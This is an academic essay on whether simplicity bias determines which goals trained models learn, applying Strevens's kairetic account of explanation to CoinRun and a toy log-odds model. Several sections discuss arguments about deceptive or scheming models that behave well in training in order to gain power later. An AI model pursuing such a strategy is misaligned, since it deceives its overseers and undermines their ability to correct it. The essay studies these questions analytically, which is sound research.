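# Does simplicity bias determine which goals models learn? A test by difference-making accounts of explanation

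## The question, the terms and a small worked model

Goal misgeneralisation is a failure in which a trained machine learning model keeps its abilities in new situations but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. Researchers have found cases of it in game-playing agents and language models. A common explanation is that training favours simple goals, so when a simple goal and a more complicated one both earn high reward, the model tends to learn the simple one.

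Whether that explanation is right depends partly on experiments and partly on what it takes for one factor among the many in a training run to be the one that made the difference. Philosophers of science have proposed theories of this kind of difference-making. On Michael Strevens's kairetic account, an explanation keeps only what a causal model needs in order to entail the event. On James Woodward's interventionist account, whether a factor made a difference depends on what would happen to the outcome if someone changed that factor and nothing else. Both theories suit training runs well because a researcher can repeat a run with a single thing changed.

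### How training selects a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters. It turns an input, such as an image of a game screen, into an output, such as "jump", through a long series of calculations that depend on the weights. Training usually starts from random weights. In reinforcement learning, the kind of training behind the best-known cases, the network acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward for certain outcomes. An algorithm works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would make rewarded actions more likely, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. This is a form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and a training run repeats it many times. The designers choose the network's architecture, the training situations and the reward, but they don't write a goal into the weights.

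*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting difficulty in general terms. Each setting θ of the weights gives a function f_θ, and training searches for a setting that scores well on the training data. Two settings, θ₁ and θ₂, may score equally well on that data and still give functions that behave differently on other inputs.

The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues adapted a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode (one play through a level); nothing else gives any reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. "Get the coin" is the intended goal, the one the designers meant training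 to instil. "Go to the right-hand end" is a proxy goal, one that earns the same reward, or nearly the same, in training but diverges from the intended goal elsewhere. An agent that ignored coins could collect full reward on every one of these levels. A training level with the coin somewhere else is a distinguishing level, because the two goals require different behaviour there. Agents trained without distinguishing levels mostly ran past the coin when it was moved.

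A proxy need not match the reward perfectly. Langosco and colleagues also built a maze of keys and chests, where opening a chest uses up a key, and rewarded the agent only for opening chests. When there are twice as many chests as keys, an agent that goes after every key it can find loses little or no reward.

### Reading a goal off behaviour

The learned goal is the outcome that a trained model reliably and competently pursues, judged by what it does in situations where the candidate goals would lead to different behaviour. This definition applies whether or not the network contains a representation of a goal. Similarly, Shah and colleagues call behaviour consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing the corresponding task well, and they allow that several goals may be consistent with the same behaviour. On its training levels, the CoinRun agent's behaviour is consistent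 with both seeking the coin and going right, so we cannot tell from those levels which goal it has learned.

Langosco and colleagues give a more exact test. For a path τ that the model follows in the new environment, p_agt(τ) is the probability of that path if the model were optimising some reward function, averaged over possible reward functions. p_dev(τ) is its probability if the model were following some policy that optimises nothing in particular. A model has misgeneralised its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average. The same method gives each candidate goal R a probability proportional to p_agt(τ | R) · η(R), where η(R) is the observer's prior weight on R. Shah and colleagues add that the model must still be capable of the intended goal in the new setting. If it isn't, as when an agent gets stuck against a wall, it has failed through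 lack of ability and not because it acquired a new goal.

The observer's prior weight η(R) could bias the result. An observer who starts out favouring simple goals will tend to attribute simple goals, and could then mistake those attributions for evidence that training produces them. In CoinRun, "go right" and "go to the tall wall" both fit most of what the agent does, and an observer might prefer "go right" just because it is shorter. The observer can address this by testing the agent where the candidate goals predict different behaviour. Langosco and colleagues did this for that pair, and their results favoured "go right".

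### What simplicity bias means

Simplicity bias is the tendency of a network and its training procedure to settle on simpler functions among those that fit the data. It is one kind of inductive bias, which is any tendency to favour one fitting function over another. This definition of simplicity bias is ambiguous because people use "simpler" for several different quantities.

In a talk published as *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2022) measures an algorithm's simplicity by its description length, the length of the code needed to write it down. The theoretical version is Kolmogorov complexity (K), the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) calls Hubinger's notion "re-writing simplicity" and points out that it depends on the programming language. Changing the language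 shifts K by at most a constant, which theorists often ignore, but Carlsmith doubts that they always can when the differences under discussion may be small. He often prefers to count the parameters that a network uses to encode an algorithm. This measure is less precise, but it involves no arbitrary choice of language, and parameters are a resource that training has to allocate.

Another measure is a function's share of parameter space, meaning how often a network with randomly chosen weights computes that function. The Levin bound connects this share to description length. It states that the probability of getting a function f is at most about 2^(−K(f)), up to a constant factor, where K(f) is the description length of f in bits. Each additional bit therefore halves the upper bound. Carlsmith suspects that this result is nearly trivial, because for any distribution over weights one can devise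 a code that gives short descriptions to the likely regions. He finds experiments with practical complexity measures more informative.

Belrose and Pope (2024) appeal to frequency in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. The output of a low-frequency function changes little when its input changes a little. Another kind of simplicity is ease of learning, which is how readily gradient descent arrives at a function. The easier function to learn need not have the shorter description, because a goal that is rewarded every few steps may be easier to learn than a more compactly stated goal that is rewarded once, at the end.

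These measures can disagree about the same pair of models. A "schemer", in this literature, is a model that behaves well in training so that it can gain power later. Schemers are simple by Hubinger's measure, because almost any long-term goal will motivate the good behaviour, so the goal can be very short. They are complex by the frequency measure, as Belrose and Pope argue, because a schemer has to drastically change its behaviour in response to a subtle cue that it has left the test environment.

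If "simpler" just means "likelier to result from training", then training favours simple goals by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. Carlsmith calls this "trivial simplicity", and Belrose and Pope make much the same complaint. An example from Hubinger shows how easy it is to slip into this usage. He describes a classifier that learns from shapes of one kind, all blue, and shapes of another kind, all red. When someone swaps the colours, he reports, the network always goes by colour. He explains this by saying that colour is simpler, easier for gradient descent to implement and favoured by the inductive biases, without distinguishing these claims. Only the claim that colour is simpler by some independent measure would explain the result, and the example by itself does not supply that measure.

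### Three claims about simplicity

"Simplicity bias explains which goals models learn" could mean any of the following:

(a) the tie-break claim: among goals that fit the training equally well, the model learns the simplest;

(b) the one-weight claim: simplicity is one weight among several, alongside such things as how well each goal fits the training and where the training started;

(c) the main-determinant claim: simplicity is the main thing that determines which goals models learn.

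Evidence for the tie-break claim (a) is not yet evidence for (c), because simplicity could break ties and still hardly matter in practice if real training seldom leaves exact ties.

Langosco and colleagues hold something close to the one-weight claim. They say goal misgeneralisation can arise only if the training environment is diverse enough for the agent to learn robust abilities and there is a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but not later. Almost every realistic task meets both conditions, they argue, so whether misgeneralisation occurs "depends mostly on" whether the inductive biases lead the model to such a proxy. This differs from the main-determinant claim because inductive biases include more than simplicity. The paper gives two separate reasons why a proxy may be easier to learn. It may use simpler or otherwise favoured features, or its rewards may be denser.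 The claim is also a conjecture, which the paper states before presenting its experiments.

Hubinger's colour example clearly illustrates the tie-break claim. Elsewhere in the talk he comes closer to the main-determinant claim, but only in describing one of two ways training might work. If path dependence is high, the final model depends on the route training took, so similar runs can produce very different models. If path dependence is low, similar runs all converge on essentially the same solution, the simplest one that fits the data. He leans "a little bit" towards low path dependence but considers both plausible. Even in the low-path-dependence picture, he adds a bias towards algorithms that run fast, and he says there are certainly other biases, most of them less well understood than the biases towards simplicity and speed.

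He argues that simplicity favours deceptive models. He treats a model as a world model, an optimisation procedure and an objective. In his account, any model that performs well on hard tasks needs roughly the same world model and procedure, so differences in complexity depend on the objective. A model that has internalised the designers' goal must encode all of that goal, so its complexity grows with the goal's. A deceptive model needs only the simplest possible long-term objective, because it can work out what the designers want as it goes along.

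Carlsmith finds it plausible that training selects for simplicity to some extent, because an algorithm that takes up fewer parameters leaves more of them free for earning reward. He also thinks that schemers can probably have simpler goals, other things equal. But he argues that any capable model will already have concepts like "honesty" or "reward" in its world model, so the only extra parameters a goal needs are those that point the model's motivation at one of these concepts. He sees little reason why pointing at a complicated concept should take many more parameters than pointing at a simple one. The reasoning that a schemer must do could also take up parameters.

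Carlsmith makes two further remarks that bear on the main-determinant claim. First, people often expect a simplicity bias because patterns in the real world tend to be simple, so a learner with this bias predicts well. That reason carries over poorly to goals, because there is no true goal for the learner to get right, setting aside some views in moral philosophy. Second, if training selected very hard for simple goals, by whatever route, we should expect schemers with the simplest possible long-term goal, even one unrelated to their training. In his toy example, a model trained in an environment full of gold coins ends up wanting to maximise hydrogen. Carlsmith is sceptical of that prediction, which seems reasonable, since in CoinRun, at least, the proxy was closely tied to what the agent had met in training.

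### The dispute over counting arguments

A related argument, called the counting argument, does not explicitly appeal to simplicity. Its premise is that very many goals would lead a model to scheme, and only a few specific goals would lead it to behave well for the right reasons. Its conclusion is that training will probably produce a schemer, unless we have some reason to expect otherwise.

Belrose and Pope answer with a parody about a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 ways of assigning an answer to every pair. Training on 992 problems fixes only 992 of those answers. Nearly every function that fits the training data therefore adds badly everywhere else, and by the logic of counting the network should learn one of these functions. In the experiment they cite, however,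 it generalised to new problems. Networks are able to represent the bad functions, since researchers have deliberately trained networks that fit their training data but do no better than chance on anything new.

Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give equal probability to each possible outcome when one has no reason to favour any. The probabilities this rule gives depend on how one divides up the outcomes. A later post, *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The probability is 1/3 if one randomly chooses two endpoints on the circumference, 1/2 if one chooses a point along a radius, and 1/4 if one chooses the chord's midpoint within the disc. The question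 has no answer until one specifies how the chord is produced, and the post argues that the same is true for the goals of AI systems.

The best reply to the parody came from readers commenting on Belrose and Pope's essay. They argued that it should count settings of the weights rather than functions, because training searches over settings and many settings can compute the same function. Suppose, to simplify, that a network is a memory of 1,000 bits. A general rule for addition takes up 100 bits and leaves 900 free, so 2^900 settings implement it. A table of memorised answers, with junk for the remaining sums, takes up 600 bits and leaves 400 free, so 2^400 settings implement it. The general rule therefore has 2^500 times as many settings, and the counting argument predicts generalisation after all. Weighting each solution by 2^(−K), where K is its length in bits, gives the same factor, which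 is why one reader called counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin".

This rescues counting from the parody but leaves the counting argument with little force of its own. The result now depends on the weights, and so on whether the parameters of a real network behave like free bits in a memory. Weighting the count also doesn't answer Belrose and Pope's complaint that nobody has said which simplicity measure applies. The 2026 post takes a middle position that seems right, treating a count as some evidence, but weaker evidence the further it is from how training actually proceeds. The dispute bears only loosely on agents like the one in CoinRun, because it concerns models that understand they are in training and would therefore behave well there whatever their goal. The reply just quoted concedes that this is far beyond CoinRun agents, for which most goals would earn low reward.

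### A small model

A toy formula helps to keep the three claims apart. It is an illustration and not a measured law, and the numbers that follow are invented. Let L be the log-odds, in bits, that a run ends with the intended goal and not with the proxy:

L = n·b − ΔK + h

Here n is the number of distinguishing episodes (plays through distinguishing levels) in training, and b is the fit the proxy loses in each one. ΔK is the extra description length of the intended goal, and h is any head start the intended goal has from the initial weights or earlier training (negative if the proxy has the head start). The formula is Bayes' rule in logarithms. The odds of the intended goal against the proxy start at 2^(−ΔK), a head start multiplies them by 2^h, and each distinguishing episode multiplies them by 2^b.

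If an intended goal is 4 bits longer than the proxy, b = 0.5 and there is no head start, then L = n/2 − 4.

| Distinguishing episodes (n) | L in bits | Odds, intended to proxy | Chance of the intended goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 1 to 16 | 6% |
| 4 | −2 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 8 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 12 | +2 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 16 | +4 | 16 to 1 | 94% |

The preference flips at n = 8, and in general at n = (ΔK − h)/b. Doubling ΔK to 8 moves the flip to n = 16. Either doubling b or giving the intended goal a 2-bit head start moves it to n = 4.

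When there are no distinguishing episodes, the formula reduces to L = h − ΔK. The tie-break claim applies to this case, but it can fail even here, since a head start of 5 bits would outweigh a ΔK of 4 bits. The one-weight claim amounts to the full formula. The main-determinant claim adds that ΔK usually outweighs n·b and h in actual training, which algebra can neither confirm nor rule out.

Small values of b are also possible. In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent collects apples for reward and can pick up shields against monsters. Monsters are nearly always present in short training episodes, so an agent that always prefers shields to apples loses little reward. Training does provide information that distinguishes this preference from the intended goal, but it exerts only weak pressure against the preference.

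Hubinger also uses these units, describing alignment as some number of bits "underwater". He says that 10 bits would be manageable, while 10,000 might mean rethinking how training works. At b = 0.5, making up those deficits would take 20 and 20,000 distinguishing episodes. But he assumes a deceptive model that behaves perfectly throughout training, so b is zero and more episodes do not help. His conclusion therefore rests only on the tie-break claim and any head start.

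Carlsmith estimates that if a model has 2^50 concepts available as goals, pointing at a typical one should take no more than about 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, that is about one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter network, and he concludes that the simplicity differences are probably very small. Under the formula's 2^(−K) weighting, however, a 50-bit difference changes a goal's weight by a factor of about 10^15. Whether the difference is negligible or overwhelming therefore depends on how strongly training favors simpler goals. Carlsmith expressly declines to assume that SGD picks models with probability in proportion to their simplicity. The toy model makes that assumption, allows only two goals and treats every distinguishing episode as equally informative, and none of these simplifications may hold in real training.

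### This goal and not which other?

The question "Why did the model learn this goal?" is incomplete because it doesn't specify an alternative. Suppose a CoinRun agent runs to the right-hand end of a level where the coin lies elsewhere. It goes there rather than getting stuck at the first obstacle because its training levels were varied enough to teach it to navigate. To explain why it goes there rather than to the coin, we have to mention that its training levels never separated the two goals, and then whatever led it to learn one rather than the other. The simplicity of "go right" may matter a good deal to the contrast with the coin and not at all to the contrast with getting stuck. In the toy model, each pair of goals has its own ΔK and its own b, so L is defined only for a pair of goals.

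We also have to specify whether the question is about a particular run or about runs of that kind. At L = −4, roughly one run in 17 ends with the intended goal. The 4 bits of extra complexity are a good explanation of why such runs usually produce the proxy. They don't explain why this one run produced the intended goal, because they were the same in the other sixteen. That explanation must involve something that varied between the runs, such as the starting weights or the order of the levels, and someone who knew the starting weights could move part of that luck into h. Shah and colleagues write that when two functions both score well, which one training produces depends on the model's inductive biases and on random effects. That is true, but it doesn't distinguish what is typical of such runs from what happened in one of them.

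The same point holds for groups of runs. Most agents that met no distinguishing episodes learn the proxy, and most that met 16 learn the intended goal. ΔK is 4 bits for all of them, so the difference between the groups comes from the distinguishing episodes. But the 4 bits again explain why the agents needed any distinguishing episodes to learn to go for the coin. Two people could agree on all these figures and still disagree about whether the data or simplicity determined the goal.

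## Strevens's kairetic account: removing whatever an explanation can do without

Michael Strevens, a philosopher at New York University, proposed a procedure for identifying which factors made a difference to an event. It starts with a description of the things that influenced the event, then deletes or loosens parts of it as long as the rest still guarantees the event. The factors that have to stay are the ones that made a difference. Strevens first presented the theory in a 2004 paper, *The Causal and Unification Accounts of Explanation Unified – Causally*, and developed it in the book *Depth* (2008). In a short essay also titled *Depth*, Strevens (2011) derives the name "kairetic" from *kairos*, Greek for a decisive point. Applied to a training run, the procedure tests whether an explanation of the learned goal can do without the data or without simplicity.

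### Influence and entailment

Strevens's account starts from causal influence, the dependence of one physical event on another that fundamental physics describes. He takes no side on what this dependence is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* lists several rival theories of causation that are compatible with his account. Such influence is almost everywhere. Strevens (2007), in *Mackie Remixed*, imagines a sultan who dies of poison while a very heavy courtier stands nearby. The courtier's gravity slightly alters the paths of the molecules in the fatal reaction, so he influenced the death, but knowing this tells us almost nothing about why the sultan died. Training runs are also full of such influences, since every episode slightly changes the weights, and so does the rounding in every calculation.

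We usually want to explain something less specific than the exact physical event. A jar has broken whichever way the shards fly, and an agent has learned to go right whatever the tenth decimal place of its weights is. Strevens wants to separate the influences that affect whether such a thing happens from the majority, which affect only how it happens.

Strevens builds on the philosopher John Mackie, who held in 1974 that a cause is a non-redundant part of a set of true conditions that together suffice for the effect. For deterministic processes, Mackie took "suffice" to mean that the conditions and the laws of nature logically entail the effect. Strevens objects that a condition can help entail an effect without helping to cause it. In one of his examples, horns always sound at the same time on the European and Asian sides of the Bosphorus, and the soldiers on each side assemble when they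 hear their own horn. The sound doesn't carry across the water, but the Asian soldiers assemble whenever the European horn sounds, so we can deduce from the European horn that they assembled.

A logical trick can also make any irrelevant fact essential to a deduction. Suppose that a vizier poisoned the sultan's wine and that a courtier had sneezed earlier. We can replace "the vizier poisoned the wine" with two true statements: "the courtier sneezed" and "either the courtier did not sneeze or the vizier poisoned the wine". The death still follows, but only if we keep the statement that the courtier sneezed.

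Strevens therefore requires causal entailment, in which each step of the deduction corresponds to a link in the physical process that produced the effect. No such process connects the European horn to the Asian soldiers, and none corresponds to the step from the sneeze to the poisoning. Strevens calls a set of statements that causally entails the event a causal model, and he draws explanations only from models whose statements are all true.

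### The broken window, step by step

Suppose that a rock broke a window, and that we begin with these premises:

1. Someone threw a red rock weighing exactly 2 kg at the window, at a particular speed and angle.
2. A passer-by stood near the window, and his gravity pulled very slightly on the rock.
3. Nothing got in the rock's way.
4. An ordinary pane of glass was in the rock's path when it arrived.
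5. By the laws of physics, a rock of that weight, thrown in that way, breaks such a pane if nothing interferes.

We can remove the passer-by, because the other premises entail the breakage without him. We can also remove the rock's colour. Premise 3 has to stay, because the other premises don't rule out that someone caught the rock.

Removing a premise is different from denying it. Strevens illustrates this with a prince who breaks a jar by throwing a cannonball. Removing the Earth's gravity from the description means saying nothing about gravity, not supposing that there is none. The description then leaves open that gravity is so strong that the ball hits the ground before it reaches the jar. It no longer entails that the jar breaks, so gravity has to stay.

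We can't remove the rock's weight entirely, because a 2-gram pebble might bounce off, but we can make it less exact. In the case of the jar, Strevens replaces "exactly 2 kg" with "between 1 kg and 10 kg", stopping at 10 kg because the thrower could not manage a heavier ball. Only the approximate weight made a difference. We can loosen the descriptions of the speed, the angle and the pane in the same way, and premise 5 becomes a law about heavy objects and brittle sheets. To explain why the shards landed where they did, we would have to keep much more of the detail.

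### Generality, cohesion and accuracy

The eliminative part of the theory, deleting and weakening, goes too far on its own. "Either a heavy object hit the window or a sonic boom did" is weaker than "a heavy object hit the window" and, with suitable laws, still entails the breakage, but nobody would think it a better explanation. Strevens therefore adds an optimising procedure, which compares the more abstract versions of the original model and selects the one with the best combination of three qualities.

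A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains how Strevens defines generality, cohesion and accuracy. A model's generality is how wide a range of possible systems it would be true of. A model is cohesive if its realisers, the specific physical ways in which it could be true, are causally similar enough to form one connected region. Strevens's partial test for cohesion is whether the paths that the realisers would take through the possible physical states form a single bundle. Rocks of slightly different weights pass this test, but a mix of rocks and sonic booms does not. Accuracy is how closely the outcome that the model entails resembles the one that occurred.

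Accuracy and generality can conflict. Angela Potochnik, in *Explanation and Understanding*, discusses Strevens's example of the orbit of Mars, where he would leave out the slight pull of the other planets. This makes the model slightly less accurate but more general, even though the pull makes a difference to the exact orbit. An event can have many optimised models, and a factor that appears in any of them counts as a difference-maker.

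### What an explanation can take for granted

An explanation may also rest on a framework, a set of facts that it presupposes and doesn't explain. If we ask why a man survived, given that somebody had poisoned him, the answer may be that he took an antidote. The poisoning belongs to the framework, so the procedure holds it fixed and tests only the other factors. A framework can also contain black boxes, parts of a system that we assume work without saying how. Strevens accepts such explanations but ranks them below standalone ones, which presuppose nothing and could in principle be traced down to physics.

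Explaining a regularity requires less detail than explaining a single event. To explain why windows break when heavy objects hit them, Strevens starts with the explanation of one breakage and drops the conditions peculiar to it, such as the thrower's position. The causal mechanism that remains explains the regularity and is also part of the explanation of each instance. Similarly, if we drop the starting weights and the order of the levels from the explanation of one agent's goal, what remains explains the goals of agents trained in that way.

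Often we also need a premise that links a familiar kind of thing to the properties the mechanism involves. For example, sodium reacts with water because its outer electrons are loosely bound, and the link is that all alkali metals, including sodium, have such electrons. Strevens requires that the link not be accidental, which means the thing would not have had the property even if it were not of that kind. If we say that agents in the CoinRun game learned "go right" because training favours simple goals, we need a link of this sort, because a mechanism that favours simple goals doesn't establish which goals are simple. The link would be that goals about direction are simpler, by some stated measure, than goals about objects.

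Biologists explain the spread of a trait by saying that animals with the trait were more likely to survive, even if each death had a deterministic cause, such as being in the wrong place at the wrong time. Strevens defends this practice because leaving out those causes makes the model much more general and only slightly less accurate. A training run with a fixed random seed is also close to a deterministic calculation, but "the proxy was 4 bits shorter" may explain its result better than a list of all its starting weights. Strevens also holds that an explanation is better if it makes the outcome more probable, so the 4 bits explain a typical run better than a rare exception.

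### The procedure applied to the small model

In the toy formula L = n·b − ΔK + h, we keep the earlier values of ΔK = 4, b = 0.5 and h = 0, so neither goal has a head start. To explain why training favoured one goal over the other, we need premises that guarantee that L is below zero where training favoured the proxy and above zero where it favoured the intended goal.

| | No distinguishing episodes | 40 distinguishing episodes |
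|---|---|---|
| L with ΔK = 4 | −4 | +16 |
| Goal that training favours | Proxy | Intended goal |
| Weakest premise about ΔK that guarantees this | ΔK is above 0 | ΔK is below 20 |
| Weakest premise that makes the goal at least 90% likely | ΔK is at least 3.2 | ΔK is at most 16.8 |

When no episodes distinguish the goals, Strevens's account removes the exact figure of 4 bits from the explanation and keeps only the fact that the proxy was simpler. This is the tie-break claim applied to a single case.

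With 40 episodes, the explanation also has to keep a premise about simplicity, because without one ΔK could be 1,000 and the intended goal would lose. But the premise "ΔK is below 20" doesn't require either goal to be simpler. It is true if the intended goal is 19 bits longer, if the goals are equally long, and if the proxy is longer. It works like the condition that gravity was not strong enough to pull the cannonball down, which few people would give as the reason why a jar broke. The premise rules out almost nothing if real goals differ by a few bits, but quite a lot if the differences approach Carlsmith's upper estimate of 50 bits.

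The data also remain in the explanation in both cases. If we hold ΔK at 4, "no distinguishing episodes" weakens to "fewer than 8", and "40 distinguishing episodes" weakens to "more than 8". If we weaken everything together, only a comparison remains, n·b + h < ΔK for the proxy and the reverse for the intended goal. Simplicity and the data both appear in this comparison, which fits the one-weight claim. The fact that simplicity remains doesn't support the main-determinant claim, because the data remain as well.

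Putting the training data in the framework changes the answer. If we ask why training favoured the proxy *given that there were no distinguishing episodes*, only ΔK and h can vary, so with no head start the answer must be that the proxy was simpler. If we instead put simplicity in the framework and ask why training favoured the proxy *given that it was 4 bits shorter*, the answer is that there were fewer than 8 distinguishing episodes. People who disagree about whether the data or simplicity determined the goal may just be taking different things for granted. Either question is legitimate, but someone who wants to show that simplicity is the main determinant of learned goals in general can't take the data for granted, since the data are the main rival.

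### Is "the simplest goal that fits" cohesive?

Any practical explanation of a training run already has a framework. Physically quite different chips can run the same weight updates, so we have to presuppose that the hardware does the arithmetic. We can then ask whether "training settled on the simplest goal that fits" is cohesive at the level above the hardware, where the realisers are weights and the updates that produced them.

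One threat is that "simplest" can refer to several measures. If the premise is true whenever the proxy is simpler by any of them, it is a disjunction like "a rock or a sonic boom", because each kind of simplicity would lead training to the proxy in a different way. Specifying a single measure removes this problem.

It doesn't remove the problem that networks may pursue the same goal by very different mechanisms. One agent that goes right might track how far it has travelled, while another might press "right" by default and react only to obstacles. Hall (2012), in *Comments on Michael Strevens's Depth*, argues that cohesion has to apply to whole causal processes and not only to their starting points. He describes two slightly different launches of a projectile. In one, the projectile hits a window, and in the other, it breaks the sound barrier and the boom shatters the glass. Two training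 runs could likewise start from almost the same weights and learn "go right" in different ways.

However, the premise is about what training favours, so the processes that must be similar are those that lead from the starting weights to a goal. Different mechanisms in the finished networks therefore don't settle the matter. Strevens also allows a lot of variety. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he counts airfoils of different materials and flexibility as causally similar enough, along with gases whose molecules scatter in different ways. If models always learn the proxy because the networks that compute it fill more of parameter space, the runs may be alike in the respect that matters, whatever mechanisms they end up with. If some networks learn it for that reason and others learn it because they happen to detect position before objects, the phrase covers unlike processes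 and fails the test.

Description length can't decide between these possibilities because it is a property of goals, and something in the training process has to make goals with short descriptions more likely. Until someone identifies what that is, "the simplest goal that fits" is best treated as an explanation with a framework. It presupposes that training somehow favours short descriptions and explains the learned goal on that basis.

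### Leaving out the optimiser

The toy formula has no term for the optimiser, the algorithm that turns rewards into changes to the weights. Counting arguments that treat training as a random draw from all possible weights leave it out too. Scientists often simplify in this way. The standard explanation of Boyle's law, that the pressure of a gas is inversely proportional to its volume, treats the molecules as infinitely small, so that they never collide. Real molecules do collide, but Strevens argues that the false assumption is harmless because collisions don't affect whether a gas obeys the law, and useful because it shows the reader that collisions don't affect this.

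By this standard, a model of training that leaves out the optimiser implies that the optimiser makes no difference to which goal the network learns. Researchers can test this claim by changing the optimiser. Someone who leaves it out only because it is hard to model hasn't justified the idealisation. Carlsmith refuses to assume that gradient descent picks models in proportion to their simplicity, which in Strevens's terms means refusing to idealise before the evidence supports it.

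The closer L is to zero, the smaller the effect needed to change which goal is ahead. Suppose the choice of optimiser adds a few bits to L or subtracts a few. With no distinguishing episodes, L is −4, so the proxy stays ahead if the effect is less than 4 bits. With 40 episodes, L is 16, so the intended goal stays ahead if the effect is less than 16 bits. With 8 episodes, L is zero, and even the smallest effect puts one goal ahead. The same idealisation can therefore be sound for one set of runs and unsound for another.

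Strevens reasons similarly about the path a process takes. An economist or biologist may explain a system's state by showing that the system would have reached it from any starting point. Some philosophers have denied that this is a causal explanation, because it leaves out the path. Strevens replies that a causal explanation should leave out the path if the path made no difference. Hubinger's picture of low path dependence describes training as this kind of process. If path dependence is high, an explanation that omits the starting weights and the order of the data omits difference-makers.

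### Objections

The reviewers in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews object that Strevens gives no way to measure generality, cohesion or accuracy, or to weigh one against another. In the small model, loosening "ΔK is 4" to "ΔK is above 0" makes the premise more general, but lowers the probability it guarantees for the proxy from 94% to barely over 50%. Strevens gives no way to decide whether the gain in generality justifies the loss of accuracy. We can avoid the difficulty by stating the outcome more exactly, for instance as "the proxy was at least 90% likely". The reviewers also suggest that Strevens's theory may have to be rejected by its own standard, since Woodward's might be more general and only slightly less accurate. This objection is weak because the trade-off applies to causal models of events, not to philosophical theories.

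The vagueness of cohesion is harder to fix. In the encyclopedia, Lauren Ross and James Woodward (the same Woodward) doubt that physics supplies an objective standard of similarity, and they ask for a more principled basis for verdicts like the one about airfoils. Hall proposes that the right standard is whichever one sorts causal processes in a way that gives informative, unified generalisations that hold widely. He admits that no one has yet built a theory of how to organise causal knowledge well. Under his proposal, though, if a single measure of simplicity predicted learned goals across many kinds of network, that would be a reason to count the networks as similar in the relevant way.

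Potochnik's objection concerns the Lotka-Volterra equations, which describe how populations of predators and prey change together. They apply to lions and zebras and to spiders and flies, pairs with little in common physically. By Strevens's standard, an explanation that uses the equations must presuppose that one population preys on the other, and so ranks below an explanation that says how the predation works. Potochnik finds no sign that scientists share this ranking. Biologists freely use properties such as fitness and camouflage, which also cover physically different cases, and Strevens himself calls scientists' explanations his most important evidence. She adds that he adopted the cohesion requirement mainly to exclude disjunctions and concedes in passing that there may be other ways to do this. She would keep frameworks and treat the explanations that use them as fully adequate. She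 thinks part of the insight is that such different communities follow the same mathematical pattern.

Strevens describes his project as descriptive, which fits badly with replying that scientists ought to prefer deeper explanations. Ross and Woodward offer him better support because, despite their doubts about cohesion, they agree that a stable pattern with very different realisers is puzzling until someone explains why it holds. This seems right for learned goals too. If networks with different mechanisms all learned the simplest goal that fits, we would learn something about each network from the pattern, as Potochnik would insist, and we would still want to know why the pattern held.

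One pattern of this kind is that magnets and fluids behave alike near their critical points, despite having very different microscopic parts. Physicists have explained it with renormalisation, a mathematical technique which shows that most of the microscopic details are irrelevant and that features such as symmetry and the number of dimensions matter. This resembles Strevens's procedure, but it groups together systems that do not seem physically similar in the way cohesion requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* reports his reply. Such systems share certain features, including correlations over long distances, and he would put the various ways they come to have those features in the framework. The explanation then shows that anything with those features behaves in the common way. The reply is consistent, but it implies that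 the renormalisation explanation, a major achievement of physics, falls short of a standalone explanation.

A counterpart for learned goals would start from something all the networks share and derive that they learn simple goals rather than complex ones, whatever the mechanism. The Levin bound has roughly this form, but it only limits how often complex functions can occur. It doesn't guarantee that any particular simple function is common, and it describes random weights rather than trained ones.

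Pre-emption, in which one cause acts before another can, raises a different problem. Billy and Suzy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Billy's rock shatters it just before Suzy's arrives. Suzy's throw would have been enough, so it seems we could delete Billy's throw from the explanation and keep hers. Ross and Woodward think Strevens can avoid this only by calling the two throws causally dissimilar, which is strange when similar rocks follow similar paths. Strevens gave a simpler answer in 2007, for a parallel case with cannonballs. Applied to the bottle, it is that we can deduce the breakage from Suzy's throw only with the premise that the bottle was still in place when her rock arrived, and Strevens doesn't allow that premise because it is false.

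That answer doesn't cover a case of Hall's in which every premise is true. Two cells, A and C, fire at the same moment. C makes D fire, and D makes E fire. A would have made E fire through another cell, B, but C blocks B. Clearly E fires because of C. Suppose the premises are that A fired, that the cells have these connections, that nothing outside interfered and that the laws governing the cells hold. These entail that E fired, since E fires whether or not C does, but they no longer entail it if we remove A. Hall also supposes that A's firing changes the colour of E's, which gives A some causal influence on E. He finds nothing in Strevens's definitions that clearly excludes A. Strevens's 2007 paper does require that the cited conditions help to produce the effect in every situation that fits the premises, but the dispute is over whether changing E's colour counts as helping to produce its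 firing.

The same thing could happen in training. Suppose an agent already goes right because of earlier training, so it collects full reward from the first episode and hardly changes. From random weights it would have learned "go right" because that goal is simpler, but simplicity made no difference in this run. There were still no distinguishing episodes, the intended goal still had no head start, and the proxy was still simpler. In the toy formula these premises entail that training favoured the proxy, so the procedure would wrongly count simplicity as a difference-maker. A researcher could expose the error by leaving the inherited goal in place, making the intended goal simpler than the proxy, and checking whether the agent still goes right.

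## Woodward's interventionist account: what changes when a factor is changed

The test suggested for the agent with the inherited goal was to change one factor, keep the others the same and see whether the outcome changes. Woodward built a theory of causation on this idea in *Making Things Happen* (2003). On his account, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. An intervention is roughly a manipulation of C that affects E only through C, if at all.

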